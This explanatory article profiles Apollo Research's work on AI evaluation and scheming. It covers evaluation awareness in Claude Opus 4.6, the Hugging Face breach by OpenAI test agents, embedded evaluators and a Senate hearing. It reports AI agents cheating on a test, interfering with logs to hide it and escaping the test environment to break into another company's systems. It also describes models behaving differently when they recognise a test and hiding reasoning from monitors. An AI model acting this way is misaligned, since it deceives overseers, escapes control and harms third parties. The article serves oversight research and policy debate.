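Apollo received an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that the team did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken a long time to design, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo told readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. It had published numbers for Sonnet 4.5 with a warning four months earlier, but it published none for Opus 4.6.

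Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), took this to mean that Apollo did not have enough time. The statement describes the choice as Apollo's own, but the schedule must have mattered, since Anthropic was already correcting the published system card on 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo first saw the model. Embedded evaluators, whom Apollo Research called for later that year, would start much earlier. The UK institute got further in three working days of testing and compared the new model with two predecessors.

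| UK AI Security Institute's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The other two rows suggest that Opus 4.6 had become better at telling tests from real use and said so less often, although the top row alone would make the problem appear to be going away. Apollo saw plenty of stated awareness in the same model, presumably because its scenarios were different. Mowshowitz predicted that later Opus models would get even better at recognizing tests and mention it even less, partly because the answer would be too obvious to need writing down. However, Anthropic has since reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

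Anthropic also tried suppressing Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and most other results barely changed. This effect is much milder than in the hypothetical example above. The finding is only as reliable as the suppression, which reduced how often the model wrote about being tested more than how often it seemed to recognise a test.

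Hobbhahn wrote on X that February, in a post Mowshowitz quotes, that it was becoming increasingly hard to tell a "genuinely aligned" model from one "merely responding to the test". He added that Apollo was working on measures that would hold up better against evaluation awareness and on more advanced scheming tests, and was hiring for both.

The writer Dylan Matthews explained in lay terms that AIs are now powerful enough to tell when people are checking them for safety, so they can act differently during the check. "This is very bad!" he wrote. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, replied that it wasn't bad. He argued that test set-ups tend to share recognisable language and components, so a model will naturally infer that they are tests, and of course it will act differently in an artificial setting than in real use.

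Krier has a point about the cause, since Anthropic had found that Sonnet 4.5 mostly voiced its suspicions in scenarios that would also strike a human reader as odd. But if a model acts differently in tests because they look like tests, the tester still doesn't know how it acts elsewhere. The disagreement between Krier and Matthews matters more for the remedy. If clumsy set-ups are to blame, more realistic ones should fix the problem, but if rising ability is to blame, each new model will need tests that are harder to recognise. The UK institute's figures somewhat support Matthews, because the newest model did best at telling the same kind of simulation from real use.

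The pseudonymous AI commentator janus wrote, "I notice that I do not feel sorry about this obstacle," because it puts shallow, deceptive or automated testing at a disadvantage. Janus argued that it pushes developers to test models in real situations, build in good values from the start, and become people to whom an AI would tell the truth even if it saw through their tests. In another post, janus mentioned helping to fix the problem and being an external contributor to Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

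Mowshowitz agreed with Krier that all this was predictable and with Matthews that it was very bad. He worried that janus's approach might amount to having no tests and hoping for the best, although he would prefer that to bad tests that people trust. An organisation like Apollo faces a further difficulty, because a developer may come to trust its own model after working with it for months but can't pass that trust on to an outsider who has to decide whether the model is safe.

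### A science of scheming

By then Apollo Research was already changing direction. On 19 January, five days before Apollo received Opus 4.6, its essay *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) argued that evaluations can find scheming in existing models but don't establish its causes. The essay calls for research into which causes larger-scale training will weaken and which it will strengthen. It also raises the question of whether scheming follows scaling laws, regular relationships that would let researchers forecast it from the amount of training, as they already do for some other properties of models.

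When Apollo Research prioritised this work over evals on 13 May, its two central questions were whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo expects alignment to get harder, partly because of the longer training tasks that worry Hobbhahn and partly because models that understand their situation better will be harder to catch. It is particularly interested in "oversight gaming", in which a model works out how people are checking it and exploits the gaps. Apollo thinks this is far easier to study than it was a year earlier, because examples now appear in models that weren't trained to produce them.

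The precursor results support the change, since Apollo's tests had failed to predict the results of even its own next set of tests. But the new research still requires measurement. To learn whether scheming grows with longer training, researchers have to measure how often it occurs at each stage, and the later models will be better at recognising that they are being tested. Apollo still runs evaluations on new frontier models, partly to separate patterns that appear across many models from the quirks of a single one. It wants tests that range from simple spot checks to fully realistic scenarios.

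## What does he want AI companies and governments to do?

Better tests take years to develop, and Hobbhahn doubts there is much time left. In a LessWrong essay in January 2025, he called it plausible that AI able to replace a top researcher at an AI company would exist by 2027. He worried that there were no detailed public plans for that case and asked the companies to write them. At a minimum, he wanted companies to keep the first such model from being stolen and to have good reason to believe it wasn't scheming when they put it to work on safety research. He also wanted them to stick with models that reason in text people can read.

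At the end of that month, he argued in *Catastrophe through Chaos* that disaster could come without one clear failure. Several things might go partly wrong at once, while companies and governments were rushed and unsure what their evidence meant. The argument is hard to test because almost any bad outcome would fit it. But if confusion is a large part of the danger, it matters a great deal who has reliable information about what happens inside AI companies, and most of his later proposals are about that.

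In April 2026 he called for grants of $100 million to automate safety research. If companies automate the work that makes models more capable, safety researchers who work at human speed will fall behind. This plan has the same weakness as the January 2025 plan, because a scheming model could deliberately do the safety research badly.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on its AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on their own. Some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives figures from later testimony by Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000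 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by trying to interfere with logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

The following week, the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted an undated X post by Hobbhahn: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He added that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

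The breach is a very direct example of this, because the agents did the damage during a test. Hobbhahn was writing about models that cause harm on their own, and for those the release date matters much less. His post would be too sweeping if applied to every kind of harm, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still far more dangerous once the public can use it.

It is less clear that the agents were scheming in his full sense. They hid what they were doing, which makes this case closer to scheming than the deletion of the Replit database. But according to Painter, the deception grew out of cheating on a test, so it looks more like the reward-seeking Apollo measured that same month than like a model pursuing a private long-term goal.

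### Why the finished model is too late

Outside testers usually see the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they share a single connection, with usage limits, with other testers. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also lists Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre among evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

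In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026), Apollo Research argues that giving external testers more time with the final checkpoint would not be enough. It says such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use new models internally long before they release them, and a misaligned one could start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A tester who sees only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, or what the staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness.

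Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had set out a more technical argument in July. A scheming model can pass the final tests only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to follow. An earlier version of the same model may lack both advantages. It might scheme clumsily, or write down plans that a later version would not. Apollo said it was very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thought this likely enough to justify looking.

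The simplest method is to test intermediate versions of the model. Evaluators with deeper access could also read the training data. If a model has learned to fake obedience, they may find that it learned this from one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from the small effects of hundreds of training tasks, which is harder to fix.

Apollo also wants to see a record of the developer's fixes. Engineers might train a model on nicer examples each time they notice alarming passages in its reasoning. Each fix is sensible, but after enough of them the engineers have in effect trained the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and the reasoning is no longer much use as a warning. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

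All this would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can let evaluators read it on its own machines and limit how much they take away. An algorithmic trick that fits in a sentence is harder to protect because an evaluator can't forget it, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements for those. It points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets.

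Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, adds that evaluators should get the raw chain of thought, the model's internal activity, versions with weaker safety training, and the ability to train the model further. Outsiders who can only send prompts can't edit a model's reasoning, so they can't run experiments like the one in which researchers cut test awareness out of o3's reasoning and its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

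The evaluators would use this access to check specific statements by the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows scheming down to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. To continue safely, Apollo argues, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

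1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The claim about internal use is no stronger than the claim about detection, because a company can say that its model never attempted subversion only if it would have noticed an attempt. Detection currently depends heavily on models reasoning in words that people can follow.

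### How far OpenAI has opened the door

Company leaders publicly took up the idea in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets out what evaluators would need for their findings to be credible. It cites posts by the heads of both companies and by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

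Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six Apollo staff will spend four months there and examine one area for each of the four claims. The pilot therefore can't end before March 2027.

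The terms fall short of the open letter in several places.

| | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What Apollo gets at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| Conversations with staff | Candid, direct and one-to-one | Free with pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
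| Publication | Findings and evidence, with temporary redactions for a few listed reasons | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a thread in which Apollo's X account explained the publication rules. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. The rule about information from employees is stricter. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo evaluator over lunch that a model once switched off a monitor, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions.

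Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack. These limits probably matter most for the claim about internal use, because staff who work with a model every day are most likely to see it do something odd, and they may well mention it in a chat message before anyone files a report.

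OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but he judged that it did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the evaluators, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It gets six weeks and can't publish results on models that OpenAI has not released, although OpenAI's board-level safety committee will see the full report. The limit on publishing would be serious for anybody who shares Hobbhahn's view of where the harm now happens.

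The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, sees a more limited role for outsiders. It accepts that they bring independence and specialist skills, but says their assessments complement a company's own safety work and can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Apollo agrees that developers know far more about their own training runs, but argues that they have little commercial reason to look for a problem that doesn't show in the product, and that the public can't check what they say they found.

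### Before the Senate

In the July essay, Apollo did not expect regulation to arrive in time, so it focused on what companies might agree to. By the end of September, Hobbhahn was asking Congress to step in. *Rogue AI* (2026), the Senate Homeland Security Committee's official page for the 30 September hearing, lists him as a witness alongside Painter, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos.

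In the account he published that day, Hobbhahn began his case with how fast AI was improving. Claude made the code for training a small AI model three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

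He presented these figures as evidence that capabilities are outpacing alignment, but they show only that capabilities are growing very fast. His claim also requires evidence that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are not keeping up. The most striking evidence of that came when Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. He said other models could be trained to translate it, but that seemed to him a very brittle solution.

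A model with partly unreadable reasoning is a problem for Hobbhahn's own programme, because readable reasoning was part of the plan he wanted in January 2025 and one of Apollo's four claims depends on it. A developer would struggle to show that it could detect subversion by such a model. But other models may not reason this way, and Apollo's own tests still rely on the chain of thought.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he asked for mandatory embedded evaluations during development and internal use, and for companies to preserve the chain of thought. Liu adds stronger monitoring during training, testing and deployment. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and told the senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. That window is compatible with the 2027 date he gave in January 2025,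 although it runs to the autumn of 2028.

The senators spent much of the hearing on who should pay when an agent causes damage. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, compared AI to any other product: "if you break it, you pay for it." He was planning a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Ohm thought existing negligence and consumer-protection law might already cover some cases, but criminal law often requires proof of intent, which is a problem when software does the hacking. For agents that injure people or damage critical infrastructure, he wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. Courts may take up the question of liability before Congress acts. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the Hugging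 Face breach. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Liability would take effect later than embedded evaluation, because a company pays damages only after the harm, and only if someone finds out what happened. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Evaluators inside a company could help with that, and the prospect of damages would give the company a reason to listen to them. Neither measure would do much about a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for, which is the kind Hobbhahn worries about most.

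The senators also disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared that slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage. Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. He may be right about what Beijing wants, but wanting to control such agents doesn't guarantee that it can. Hobbhahn then told Gallego that researchers lack a reliable way to monitor reasoning they can't read.

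Embedded evaluation need not slow a company much by itself. Apollo points out in its July essay that evaluators can work alongside a training run, while tests of the finished model delay its release. But a company that discovers subversion halfway through training should presumably stop and deal with it, and then Ernst's objection applies in full.

The day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". OpenAI later presented its embedded evaluators as part of keeping those commitments. Kim told the hearing that voluntary promises would not be enough.

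### Who pays the tester

Apollo stands to gain from much of what Hobbhahn recommends. It takes money from companies whose models it evaluates, it has been a public benefit corporation since January 2026, and it sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents. A law requiring embedded evaluations would bring it work, and public worry about deceptive agents helps sell Watcher.

The AI Evaluator Forum offers a reasonable standard for judging this in its letter. It says embedded evaluators should disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, AI companies should not own or govern them, and no payment should depend on what they find. It allows payment for the evaluation itself but rules out other significant business with the same companies. That standard would allow selling Watcher to a bank but not a large contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include conflict disclosures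 and cooling-off periods. Transluce went further and takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

These interests would tempt Apollo to exaggerate, but its need for access gives it a reason to understate. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to the same problem. A tester who depends on goodwill may soften a finding or decide not to ask for something.

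Apollo's record gives some reassurance on this point. It advised Anthropic against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, and it declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 when its tests had produced too little evidence. But outsiders can't know whether Apollo held back other criticisms. As for exaggeration, the case for deeper access doesn't depend only on Apollo. Transluce, IAPS and the academics who signed the open letter also want it, and many of them have nothing to sell to AI companies.

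Hobbhahn asked the Senate to make evaluations mandatory. This would largely solve Chan's problem, because a company could no longer shut out every tester it disliked. It would also guarantee Apollo a market. But if the developer still chose and paid its own evaluator, it could hire a more lenient one next time. The open letter calls for funding that continues even after an unflattering report, which would require someone other than the developer to control the money.
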